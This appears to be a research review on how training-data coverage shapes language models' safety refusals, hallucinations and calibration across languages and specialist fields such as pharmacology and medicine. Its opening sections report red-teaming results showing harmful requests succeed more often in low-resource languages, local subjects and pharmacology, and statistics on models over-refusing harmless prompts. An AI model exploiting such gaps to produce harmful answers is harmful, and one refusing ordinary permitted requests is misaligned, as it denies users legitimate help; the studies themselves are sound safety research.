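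Local subject matter can be harder for models than an unusual script. One of Kabir and colleagues' sources contains requests based on Bangladeshi court records and news reports. In Bangla script, the models answered 53.9% of these appropriately, compared with 81% to 83% for three international safety datasets. The result for local requests was almost the same in Latin letters, at 53.1%. Most of the local requests were at the highest severity level, but the models appropriately answered 79.6% of all requests at that level, so severity does not explain the gap.

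*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* also found that results varied by subject. In Nigerian Pidgin, requests involving cultural stereotypes and discrimination succeeded 44% of the time, while requests for harmful instructions succeeded 27% of the time. The models rarely refused the requests about stereotypes in any language, including English, so thin coverage of Pidgin is not the only explanation. Developers may have trained the models to be more permissive on this subject. The models refused 40% of requests involving political manipulation in English, 32% in Pidgin and 12% in Yoruba.

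Faruna, by contrast, found no category of harm in which changing the language weakened safety behavior less than in the others. But the test was so small that it could have detected only very large differences between categories.

Models also refuse harmless requests at very different rates. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark on South Asian subjects such as caste and local politics, Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. Llama and Qwen models refused about 22% to 33% of harmless prompts in most languages.

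### Medicine, chemistry and law

Specialist subjects are a harder test of the coverage argument because a model may fully understand a technical request in English. For *SoSBench*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 harmful requests in each of six scientific fields and sent them to 26 models. Pharmacology had the highest rate of policy-violating answers in 24 of the 26 models. The table gives rates for three of the models.

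| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Medicine | Pharmacology | Physics | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.8% | 12.2% | 33.2% | 41.8% | 10.4% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.4% | 31.4% | 57.0% | 85.0% | 41.0% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 14.6% | 12.8% | 25.6% | 28.8% | 11.0% | 13.4% |

Jiang and colleagues suggest that models are weaker in fields that earlier safety benchmarks covered less, but their comparison of benchmarks offers only mixed support. None of the earlier science benchmarks it lists covers pharmacology or psychology, yet GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did about as well in psychology as in biology or chemistry. The subjects in benchmarks also may not match those in a company's safety training. Any weaker results in pharmacology may instead have occurred because those requests looked more like legitimate professional questions.

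Extra training in a subject can make a model less safe. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, tested 15 models on 1,100 high-risk medical requests. GPT-5.3 gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of them, while a medically specialized version of Llama 3 did so for 62.7%. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 1.6%, but UltraMedical, a version of it with further medical training, did so for 61.2%. Another medical version of the same model gave unsafe answers to only 4.8%, so medical training does not have to erase safety behavior. More medical text alone did not protect these models, and some of the training may have weakened refusals they had already learned.

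The results for chemistry vary even more between models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that refusal rates on one set of harmful chemistry questions ranged from 1.3% for Qwen2.5 72B to 92.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. This variation is more likely due to differences in safety training than to the supply of chemistry text on the web.

There is less evidence about law. *PolicyAlign* (2026) trains a model directly on written safety policies, partly because good training examples may be scarce or expensive in medicine, law and finance. It reports improved safety in all three fields with few refusals of harmless requests. This suggests missing safety data may be part of the problem, but the study does not compare fields by how much safety data they originally had.

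None of these studies of specialist subjects measured how common the subject was in either pretraining or safety training. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) comes closest for pretraining, using a search index to count hazardous chemical terms in training data. Some rare terms associated with weapons appeared often in languages other than English, so an English-only count would have been too low. Common chemical names appeared mostly in harmless contexts, so counting them is a poor way to measure dangerous material. The study did not relate these counts to refusals.

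*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) used an automated search to find subjects that Tülu 3 refuses, then compared them with the model's published fine-tuning data. Outsiders can therefore question a model to learn some of what its safety training covered. But the comparison started from subjects known to be in the data, so it did not test whether the model was less safe on subjects the data left out.

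The claim that thin coverage weakens refusals on specialist subjects still rests on an analogy with languages. The analogy is imperfect because a model that has seen little text in a language may not understand a request at all, while a request in English about a rare subject still uses familiar words and grammar. A model might recognize a dangerous purpose without knowing the technical details, or miss the danger because it lies in one obscure term.

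## False statements about rarely recorded facts

Researchers can test coverage more directly with individual facts than with specialist subjects, because they can count how often a fact appears in published training data. A mathematical theory also links these counts to how often a model hallucinates.

Birthdays are the standard example of rarely recorded facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in the autumn. A model can't work out a birthday from other facts, so the date has to come from the training text. By contrast, a model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can add two numbers it has never seen together.

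### Estimating what the training data missed

The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the probability that the next observation from a source will be of something new. It equals the share of observations so far that are of things seen exactly once. Suppose a corpus contains ten statements of people's birthdays: four about Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about three local councillors. The estimated probability that the next statement concerns someone new is 3/10, or 30%.

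This works because a statement removed at random from the ten can stand in for the next one. The chance that none of the other nine mentions the same person is exactly 30%, since this happens only when the removed statement is about one of the councillors. With n observations, the estimate's typical error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in a model's pretraining data concern people whose birthday appears only once. About 20% of any further statements from the same source would then concern people whose birthdays are not in the data. A base model, which has had only pretraining, learns to produce statements in roughly the same proportions as its training text. About 20% of the birthdays it states will therefore be for people whose birthdays were not in the data, and for each of them 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Kalai and colleagues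 conclude that such a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If a corpus mentions 80 people's birthdays ten times each and 20 people's birthdays once each, those 20 are 20% of the people, but their birthdays make up only 20 of the 820 statements, or 2.4%.

The predicted errors also occur for birthdays that never appear in the data, so a model could memorize every birthday it saw once and still make these errors. The estimate gives an error rate for a class of facts but doesn't identify which answers will be wrong.

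### The Kalai–Vempala bound

Kalai and Vempala (2023) turned this reasoning into a theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They define calibration by how often a model generates a statement, rather than by the confidence it expresses. A model is calibrated if, at every probability, the statements it generates with that probability have the same average frequency in the source of its training text. For example, the statements it generates with a probability of one in a million must have an average frequency of one in a million in that source.

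With 99% probability, the share of a model's statements that are false is then at least:

S − M − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

S is the share of the n training statements that occur exactly once. M is the model's miscalibration, which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model and at most 1. F is the number of true statements of the kind in question, and H is the number of plausible false ones.

Kalai and Vempala's example is a post about who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. Suppose the training data contains a million such posts, and half of them report a lunch that no other post mentions. Suppose also that there are a million false possibilities for every true one, and that M is 0.05. The model's false-statement rate is then at least 0.5 − 0.05 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 44%.

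Pretraining tends to make M small. If a model gave too much probability to a whole group of statements, scaling down that group's probability would lower the pretraining loss, so a flexible enough model will tend to learn the correction. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

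The theorem also rests on assumptions about facts and training data, and some matter much more than others.

| Assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Each document contains at most one statement of the relevant kind | The mathematics becomes more complicated, but the argument should still work |
| Every training statement is true | The model can also repeat errors from its training data, so its false-statement rate may be higher |
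| False possibilities vastly outnumber true ones | Guesses are often right, as on a true-or-false question, and the bound can fall below zero |
| Every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency | The model may be able to infer some unseen truths from patterns |
| Training statements are independent samples from an unchanging source | The Good–Turing estimate can be wrong, for example because copies of one page make a rare fact look common |

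The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true fails wherever facts follow a pattern. If someone eats the same lunch in the same place every day, a model can correctly state what they ate on a day it never read about. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that under the original assumptions a model has almost no chance of making a discovery, because nearly every unseen statement is false. They trained models to propose materials and DNA changes, using datasets that differed in the share of facts that occur only once. A larger share consistently led to more correct predictions of results from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. In a field with strong patterns, a model trained on a high share of facts seen once can therefore give useful new answers as well as false ones.

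Kalai and Vempala's bound also requires equal expected frequency. Without this requirement, the bound weakens as the training set grows and eventually becomes vacuous, so it does not rule out that enough data would eliminate hallucinations. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, give a bound that does not have this requirement and does not weaken with more data.

A model that only repeats sentences from its training data is badly calibrated but makes no false statements, provided the data is accurate. Das and Srivastava prove that a model that produces unseen statements will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated, if most unseen statements are false and each is as likely as any other to be true. Poor calibration therefore helps a model avoid hallucinating only if the model stops making claims that go beyond its data.

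### Adding questions and "I don't know"

The 2023 bound is less useful for birthdays than the simple 20% example suggests. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so 300 × F/H is 300/364, or about 0.82. Subtracting that from 0.20 gives a negative number, so the bound guarantees nothing. The theorem also assumes that the model writes without a prompt, and it does not account for an answer of "I don't know".

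The 2025 paper addresses all three limits by comparing the task of producing a valid answer with the task of judging whether a given answer is valid. Any language model can act as a judge by accepting every answer to which it gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when it writes answers is at least about twice its error rate as a judge. For a birthday missing from the training data, the model can judge no better than chance and is wrong about half the time, so it will almost always be wrong when it states such a birthday.

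For arbitrary facts, they assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the answers to other questions. With 99% probability, the error rate is at least:

S − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − M

N is the number of training examples, including those that answer "I don't know", and S is the share of them whose question receives a real answer exactly once. E is the number of possible wrong answers, and M is a simpler measure of miscalibration. For birthdays, 2/E is 2/364, or about 0.005. If S is 20% and M is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% with a hundred million examples and 7.7% with one million, but with a thousand there is no guarantee. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate close to S, so the estimate is nearly exact with enough data.

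Independence matters because a model that has read one twin's birthday can work out the other's. The result applies only to calibrated models. A program that gives stored answers to a fixed list of questions and says "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, but it would predict text poorly. Companies can move a model toward this behavior with training after pretraining.

### Accuracy on rare and common facts

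Real models have made far more errors than the theory requires. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) compared models' answers with the number of relevant documents in their pretraining data. For a question about where Dante was born, for example, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They then checked one of the counted documents by hand for each of 300 questions. A third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

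BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when its training data contained around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when it contained around 10,000. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get facts wrong if they appear more than once in its training data, so most of BLOOM's errors must have had other causes, such as limited capacity.

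People given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested cause and effect directly. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions from the training data, and retrained the model from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It changed little on the rarest ones, because the first model already got most of those wrong.

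One drawback of this kind of count is that the forecaster must already know the right answer. Documents that mention Dante are easy to count, but to know to count those that mention both Dante and Florence, the forecaster must know that he was born there. Counts of one name alone did not correlate with accuracy on questions where the two names appeared together in fewer than five documents.

The choice of corpus matters less. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the same trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five English-language collections, and the correlations between the rankings were 0.87 to 0.97. An outsider could therefore use an open corpus to study a closed model, as long as the model's English training data resembles these collections.

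### When a common association wins

A model can also make a false statement about something it has learned. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart recorded for Warner Bros. but did not play with the All-Stars. Both recorded for Warner Bros., and Clapton played with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart. The model chose Clapton, perhaps because its training text links Clapton more strongly with the record label.

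To test the effect of frequency, the team gave three models further training on text about 50 pairs of invented people. The two people in each pair shared four facts, but the text could mention one of those facts more often for one person than for the other. A dose from 0 to 1 set the size of this imbalance. The table shows how much the imbalance shifted a model's preference between the two people as answers, measured as a difference in log-probability and averaged over three training runs.

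| Model | Dose 0 | Dose 0.5 | Dose 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.064 | 0.054 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.131 | 0.232 | 0.221 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.013 | 0.095 | 0.564 | 0.531 |

The average slope is positive for every model, which is good evidence that exposure affects answers. But Ministral's slope is about ten times Llama's, so the same imbalance in training text can affect models very differently. The experiment also measured preferences between two answers, and a small shift in preference may not change which answer the model gives.

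Tong and colleagues also sorted errors by apparent cause. They attributed 37% of errors on trivia questions to missing knowledge and 48% to wrong knowledge, where a model firmly favored a false answer. On questions about scientists, they attributed 43% to missing knowledge and 35% to distraction by something in the question. These labels are approximate, but they suggest that a complete list of the facts a model never learned would explain less than half of its errors on these tests.

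Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for the correct answer inside models that had just given a wrong one. In a substantial share of failures, they could decode the correct answer's first token from the middle layers, even though the model output a different one. When they strengthened the correct token at the last step, most of the models they studied selected it in the majority of failures. Most of the full answers were still wrong, so the presence of the first token does not show that a model has learned the whole fact.

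### Predicting errors from 1.3 trillion tokens

Counting how often a question's words appear in the training data is easier, because it does not require the answer. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested whether such counts predict hallucination, using the RedPajama models, whose 1.3 trillion tokens of training text are public. They used a suffix array to count sequences of one to five tokens from each question and from the model's answer. They also had GPT-4o pick out key phrases, such as "authors of Communist Manifesto", and counted those.

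For TriviaQA and NQ-Open, two sets of general-knowledge questions, the frequency of the question's wording predicted correct answers with an AUC of about 0.6. For CoQA, where the model finds the answer in a passage, question frequency predicted correct answers no better than chance.

How often an answer appeared in the training text predicted its accuracy less consistently. Very common answers to general-knowledge questions were often false, perhaps because the model used stock phrases. Among less common answers, the more frequent ones were more likely to be correct. In CoQA, more frequent answers were much more likely to be correct.

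In all three sets, the probability the model gave its own answer was a better predictor than any count. The team then trained small classifiers to identify false answers, first from this probability alone and then with counts and the probability of the question added. Half of the answers in each test were false, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The table compares the most accurate classifier of each kind.

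| Question set | Answer probability only | With counts and question probability |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.6% | 78.1% |
| NQ-Open | 64.2% | 73.3% |
| CoQA | 71.2% | 72.8% |

The counts helped most on NQ-Open, but the size of the gain is uncertain. One type of classifier improved from 55.2% to 73.3%. This comparison overstates the benefit of the counts, because a simple cut-off on the answer's probability already reached 64.2%. That figure had a standard deviation of 12.6 points across five random splits of the data. The gain probably does not come from the question's probability, since classifiers that combined that probability with a different summary of the counts reached at most 61.2%.

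An AUC of 0.6 is too low to pick out individual false answers reliably. The word "Manifesto" appears about 1.6 million times in the training text, but that count is a poor measure of how often any particular fact about the *Communist Manifesto* appears there. The probability the model assigns to its answer works better, but it is available only after the model has answered, so it can detect errors but not predict them.

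### A weak correlation in medical coding

In one medical task, newer models' errors show almost no relationship with frequency. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 phrases from hospital discharge summaries and asked for the matching code from SNOMED CT, a standard list of medical concepts. Between 14% and 19% of the codes the models produced did not exist in the current US edition.

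The correlation between a concept's frequency and the rate of invented codes was −0.039. It was statistically significant, but frequency accounted for only about 0.15% of the variation. The frequency of the exact phrase made no significant difference.

However, the researchers estimated frequency from 100,000 discharge summaries, not from the models' training data. A common diagnosis may appear often on medical websites but rarely beside its numerical code. The researchers would need to count texts that contain both, much as Kandpal and colleagues counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The correlation also measures a straight-line relationship, so it can miss an effect that depends on whether a concept appears ten times or a thousand.

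The study counted only codes that do not exist. GPT-5.2 gave the right code for 30% of phrases and Claude Opus 4.6 for 45%, so many other answers were real codes for the wrong concept. Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing system, but their result on frequency does not depend on comparing the models with that system. Invented codes almost disappeared when the models chose from a short list of real codes.

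### Familiar names and missing facts

A model's activations may show whether it has learned about a subject, without anyone counting how often the subject appears in its training text. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked small Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labeled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong. They then looked for features that differed between the two groups, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

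Some features were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same pair of features distinguished known from unknown names of all four types. They also behaved as expected on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline almost every question, and could make it decline even a question about a famous player. It also reduced the attention from later parts of the model to the name, which may prevent them from retrieving facts about it. Strengthening the known-name feature had a smaller, opposite effect. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but strengthening this feature made it invent an answer.

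The researchers found these features in the base model, which had not yet learned to decline questions. Later training therefore seems to have connected the answer "I don't know" to a signal that pretraining had already produced.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced the internal workings of a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and reported a similar mechanism. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* explains that the model declines to answer by default, and that features for familiar things suppress this default. The mechanism misfires when a name is familiar but the model has not learned the fact in question. The model then answers anyway and may invent something.

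A model with this mechanism might be safest when asked about people it has never encountered, since it declines those questions. It would be more likely to make false statements about people whose names appear often enough in its training data to seem familiar but whose birthdays or degrees hardly appear. Someone who counted only names would overestimate how well the data covers these people.

Ferrando and colleagues did not compare their features with training counts, so the features may reflect what a model has learned more closely than how much text it was trained on. They also found a feature in an earlier Gemma chat model that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. Excluding questions the model declined to answer, this feature predicted errors with an AUC of 0.73. That is higher than the 0.6 for question frequency in RedPajama, although the models and questions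 differed.

### How often models guess

When a model doesn't know a fact, it makes a false statement only if it answers instead of declining. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) measures how often models do this on difficult factual questions from many fields. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. At the test's launch in November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 both answered 39% of questions correctly, but Grok 4 answered 64% of the rest wrongly and GPT-5 81%. Grok 4 therefore gave false answers to about 39% of all the questions and GPT-5 to about 49%.

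A model with less knowledge does not necessarily guess more. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had lower accuracy but also low hallucination rates, and *AA-Omniscience* suggests that such models may suit tasks in which they can use tools to look up missing facts. Other models with low accuracy had high hallucination rates because they often guessed.

Developers can train a model to decline to answer more often. Google included examples of declining in Gemma 2's training and found that they improved its factual reliability. But most tests give developers little reason to train for this. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will score higher than an equally knowledgeable one that declines.

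They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine. A model that is 80% sure would then lose one point on average by answering, so it does better to decline.

Training of this kind limits what coverage can predict. Suppose two models have the same knowledge gaps and each fails to answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If one guesses on 10% of those 60 and the other on 80%, the first gives 6 false answers and the second 48. Training data could be used to identify the facts both models lack, but predicting how many false statements a user would see also requires each model's guessing rate.

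## Calibration, flattery and deception across languages

A rule such as "answer only when 90% sure" works across languages only if 90% confidence goes with 90% accuracy in each of them. Researchers usually measure departures from this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

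ECE = (n₁/N) × |acc₁ − conf₁| + … + (n_B/N) × |acc_B − conf_B|

N is the total number of answers, and B is the number of bins. For each bin, n is the number of answers, acc is their accuracy, and conf is their average confidence. The following invented example has 100 answers in three bins.

| Answers in bin | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 50% | 20 points | 4 points |
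| 30 | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 50 | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 5 points |

The ECE is 9 points. This model is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the highest, and the two errors almost cancel in the overall averages of 69% confidence and 68% accuracy. ECE has no sign, so it does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

### Low accuracy without overconfidence

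Having little training data in a language can make a model less accurate in that language without making it overconfident. If a model gets 30% of its Lao answers right and is 30% confident in each, its expected calibration error is zero.

Llama 3.1 8B had low expected calibration error (ECE) in many languages where it got most answers wrong. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on Belebele, a reading test with four options per question, in 122 languages and written forms. It got 87.8% of answers right in English, with an ECE of 4.0 points, and 32.5% right in Lao, with an ECE of 2.1. In the 30 languages and written forms where accuracy was between 25% and 40%, ECE never exceeded 6.8 points. ECE was far higher in Japanese (29.9) and in the two written forms of Chinese (24.4 and 30.6), although the model answered most of those questions correctly.

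The low calibration error in Lao is not very reassuring, because the model was mostly guessing and had low confidence in all its guesses. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.60 in Lao and 0.88 in English. A confidence score can have a low ECE and carry no information about individual answers. *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) included a baseline that used only the model's overall accuracy. Its ECE was about 4 points on one set of questions, but its AUC was 0.5.

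Other models also stay calibrated as their accuracy falls. Mitra and Agrawal (2026), in *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, found that Qwen3-4B's accuracy on Belebele fell from 80% in high-resource languages to 46% in Urdu and Yoruba, while its ECE, after a standard correction to the model's confidence, stayed between 9 and 11 points.

A model can be about equally well calibrated in many languages and still be less useful in some of them, because it is confident less often. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's gpt-6-luna 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, and asked it to choose the user's intent from a list. Accuracy was 78% in English and as low as 60% in other languages, but expected calibration error (ECE) in every language was within 1.8 points of English. An application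 that acts only on answers with at least 90% confidence would automatically handle 59% of the requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. The model chose the right intent for "hey siri what's the time" in all three languages, but its confidence was 98% in English, 52% in Swahili and 30% in Javanese.

The calibration did not hold on a harder task, judging how one sentence relates to another. On that task, gpt-6-luna's ECE differed detectably from its English ECE in 10 of 14 languages, and 29% of the Urdu answers that passed the threshold were wrong.

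### Calibration by language and model

Zhou and colleagues also tested eight models on MMMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 15 languages.

| Model | ECE in English | Average ECE in 14 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 9.1 | 26.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9 | 34.2 |
| Phi-4 | 20.5 | 27.1 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 20.7 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.8 | 21.2 |
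| Qwen3 8B | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 28.7 | 27.2 |

Seven of the eight models were better calibrated in English. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 on text in 29 languages and Qwen3 on text in 119, and the calibration gap between English and the other languages is much smaller in Qwen3. That fits the idea that pretraining on more languages helps, although Qwen3's corpus is also twice as large.

Llama's calibration seems to differ between English and all other languages, rather than worsening steadily from high-resource to low-resource languages. Its ECE averages 23.0 points in the six low-resource languages and 23.8 in the eight high-resource ones other than English. Its lowest ECE outside English is 8.2, in Yoruba. Gaikwad found a similar split in the same model's refusals. Aya's calibration does differ by resource level, with an average ECE of 29.6 points in the low-resource group and 24.7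 in the high-resource group.

Some of these figures deserve little weight. Mistral got 0.1% of the Bengali questions right, when guessing would give 25%, and Zhou and colleagues advise against interpreting calibration where accuracy is at or below chance. Llama's reported ECE of 41.9 points in Chinese also conflicts with its other Chinese results. With its accuracy of 23.1% and average confidence of 23.2%, an ECE that high would require confidence close to zero on nearly all the correct answers, but confidence on those answers averaged 22.2%. Without Chinese, Llama's average ECE across the non-English languages is still about 22 points.

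Llama and Aya also erred in opposite directions. Llama was underconfident outside English, where its average confidence was 34.5% and its accuracy 41.2%. Aya was overconfident, with an average confidence of 76.9% across all the languages and fewer than half of its answers right.

More recent evidence points to mild overconfidence. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 "decision models", language models fine-tuned to give a probability for each option in a list. Companies use such models to route requests or block harmful ones. The table compares some of the 13 other languages with English on the same questions. The last column gives the accuracy of answers that passed a confidence threshold set to give 95% accuracy in English.

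| Language | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Accuracy above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% |

On average, confidence fell about half as much as accuracy, so the error rate among the accepted answers doubled in Tamil, from 5% to 10%. The largest mismatch was in Swahili safety judgments, where confidence fell 11.6 points less than accuracy. A filter for harmful content could therefore be wrong more often in Swahili without a matching drop in its confidence scores.

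In some cases, the model mattered as much as the language. The eight decision models built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. No one could have predicted this difference from Tamil's share of the web.

The true gaps are probably larger than the table shows. Language models translated 21% of the non-English questions, and the decision models answered these more accurately than human-translated ones. On Belebele, the accuracy gap between Tamil and English was 15.3 points with human translations and 6.2 with language-model translations.

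People often judge a model's confidence from its wording, since they rarely see its probabilities. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measures how often answers with strongly confident wording are wrong. For GPT-4o, the rate was 11% in English and higher in every other language tested. It was highest in Mandarin, at 18%. Mandarin text is plentiful, so a scarcity of text is unlikely to be the main cause.

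### What repairs confidence

Some of the miscalibration comes from training after pretraining. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three pretrained models to follow instructions, using data from high-resource languages. They tested the models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one in 29 languages and the other in 42. In Yoruba, which was absent from the instruction data, the models' confidence rose while their accuracy stayed the same.

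Their remedy, label smoothing, needs no Yoruba data. Training normally rewards a model for giving the correct next token a probability of 100%. Label smoothing reserves a small part of that target, such as 10%, and spreads it evenly over all tokens, so training rewards extreme confidence less. On the 42-language test, training on one set of instruction data raised Gemma 2 2B's ECE from 5.1 to 31.7 points. With smoothing, the ECE was 4.4 and accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Smoothing helped less on the other test, where the same training raised Gemma's ECE from 4.0 to 17.1 points without smoothing and to 8.7 with it.

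Developers can also correct a finished model with temperature scaling, which divides the scores behind the model's probabilities by a number T chosen on questions with known answers. A value above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme without changing which answer ranks first. Du and colleagues chose a separate T for each language from 500 examples, which lowered the average ECE from 4.1 to 2.9 points. Applying the English value to every language made the models underconfident.

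Temperature scaling cannot make a model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. When Du and colleagues raised the threshold for Tamil until accepted answers were again 95% accurate, only 60% of answers met it, compared with 85% in English.

Zhou and colleagues looked for a better signal inside the model. They applied its final step, which turns activations into token probabilities, to each earlier layer and recorded how much probability that layer gave to the model's eventual answer. In English, Llama's calibration improved all the way to the last layer. In most other languages, it was best in somewhat earlier layers, starting around layer 24 of 32, and then got worse. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the last layers adapt the model's output to English because so much of the later training is in English.

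For each language, LACE averages the probabilities from the layers that are better calibrated than the last one. On MMMLU this lowered Llama's ECE from 22.4 to 6.0 points and Aya's from 24.4 to 11.4. A further correction for each language brought both below 4. The comparison with older methods gives LACE an advantage, because the older corrections used one setting for all languages. But Llama's drop to 6.0 came from the choice of layers alone, so the earlier layers seem to contain better information about confidence.

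LACE needs questions with known answers in every language. The main experiments used 1,000 per language, though 500 led to nearly the same choice of layers. Kyriakou and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement by training a small classifier on a model's activations for French questions only. With Qwen3 8B, the classifier separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.82 in French on one test. It also worked in English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese, though generally less well in languages less similar to French. All six languages have plenty of text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would work in a language with little text, such as Yoruba.

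Translating the question into English is a simpler fix. When Mitra and Agrawal gave Qwen3-4B English versions of the Urdu and Yoruba questions, accuracy rose from 46% to 85% and ECE fell from 9.4 to 6.5 points. The same change did not help Llama. In Yao and colleagues' tests, translation reduced the difference in how often correct answers passed the 90% threshold to about one point.

### Hallucination rates in 30 languages

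In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) found no tendency for models to state more falsehoods in languages with little text, although one might be expected if models know less in those languages. They generated 51,133 questions from Wikipedia articles in 30 languages and collected long answers from 11 open models. A detector compared each answer with the article and marked the false or unsupported tokens.

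The detector makes mistakes, so the researchers adjusted its count:

hallucination rate = (precision × marked tokens) / (recall × all tokens)

Suppose the detector marks 100 of 1,000 tokens, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.75. Then 60 of the marked tokens are hallucinated, and they make up three quarters of all hallucinated tokens. The estimated rate is therefore 60/0.75 = 80 tokens in 1,000, or 8%.

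The hallucination rate did not correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl or its number of Wikipedia articles. The lowest rate was 5.83% in Sindhi, which has about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, and the highest was 16.81% in Hebrew. Models produced more hallucinated tokens per answer in high-resource languages, but only because their answers in those languages were longer. Across languages, the correlation between answer length and hallucination rate was −0.05.

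Obaid ul Islam and colleagues do not establish why the rate is unrelated to the amount of text. One possible reason is that they did not measure how much of the question an answer covered. A short, vague answer in Sindhi can contain few false tokens and still omit most of what the user asked. The questions also came from each language's own Wikipedia, so they differed between Sindhi and Hebrew.

The detector may also be less reliable in low-resource languages. The researchers estimated its precision and recall mostly from answers into which GPT-4 had inserted errors. They had human annotations only for Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, where the two kinds of data gave similar estimates (a correlation of 0.83). If the detector misses natural errors in Sindhi more often than inserted ones, the estimated rate for Sindhi is too low.

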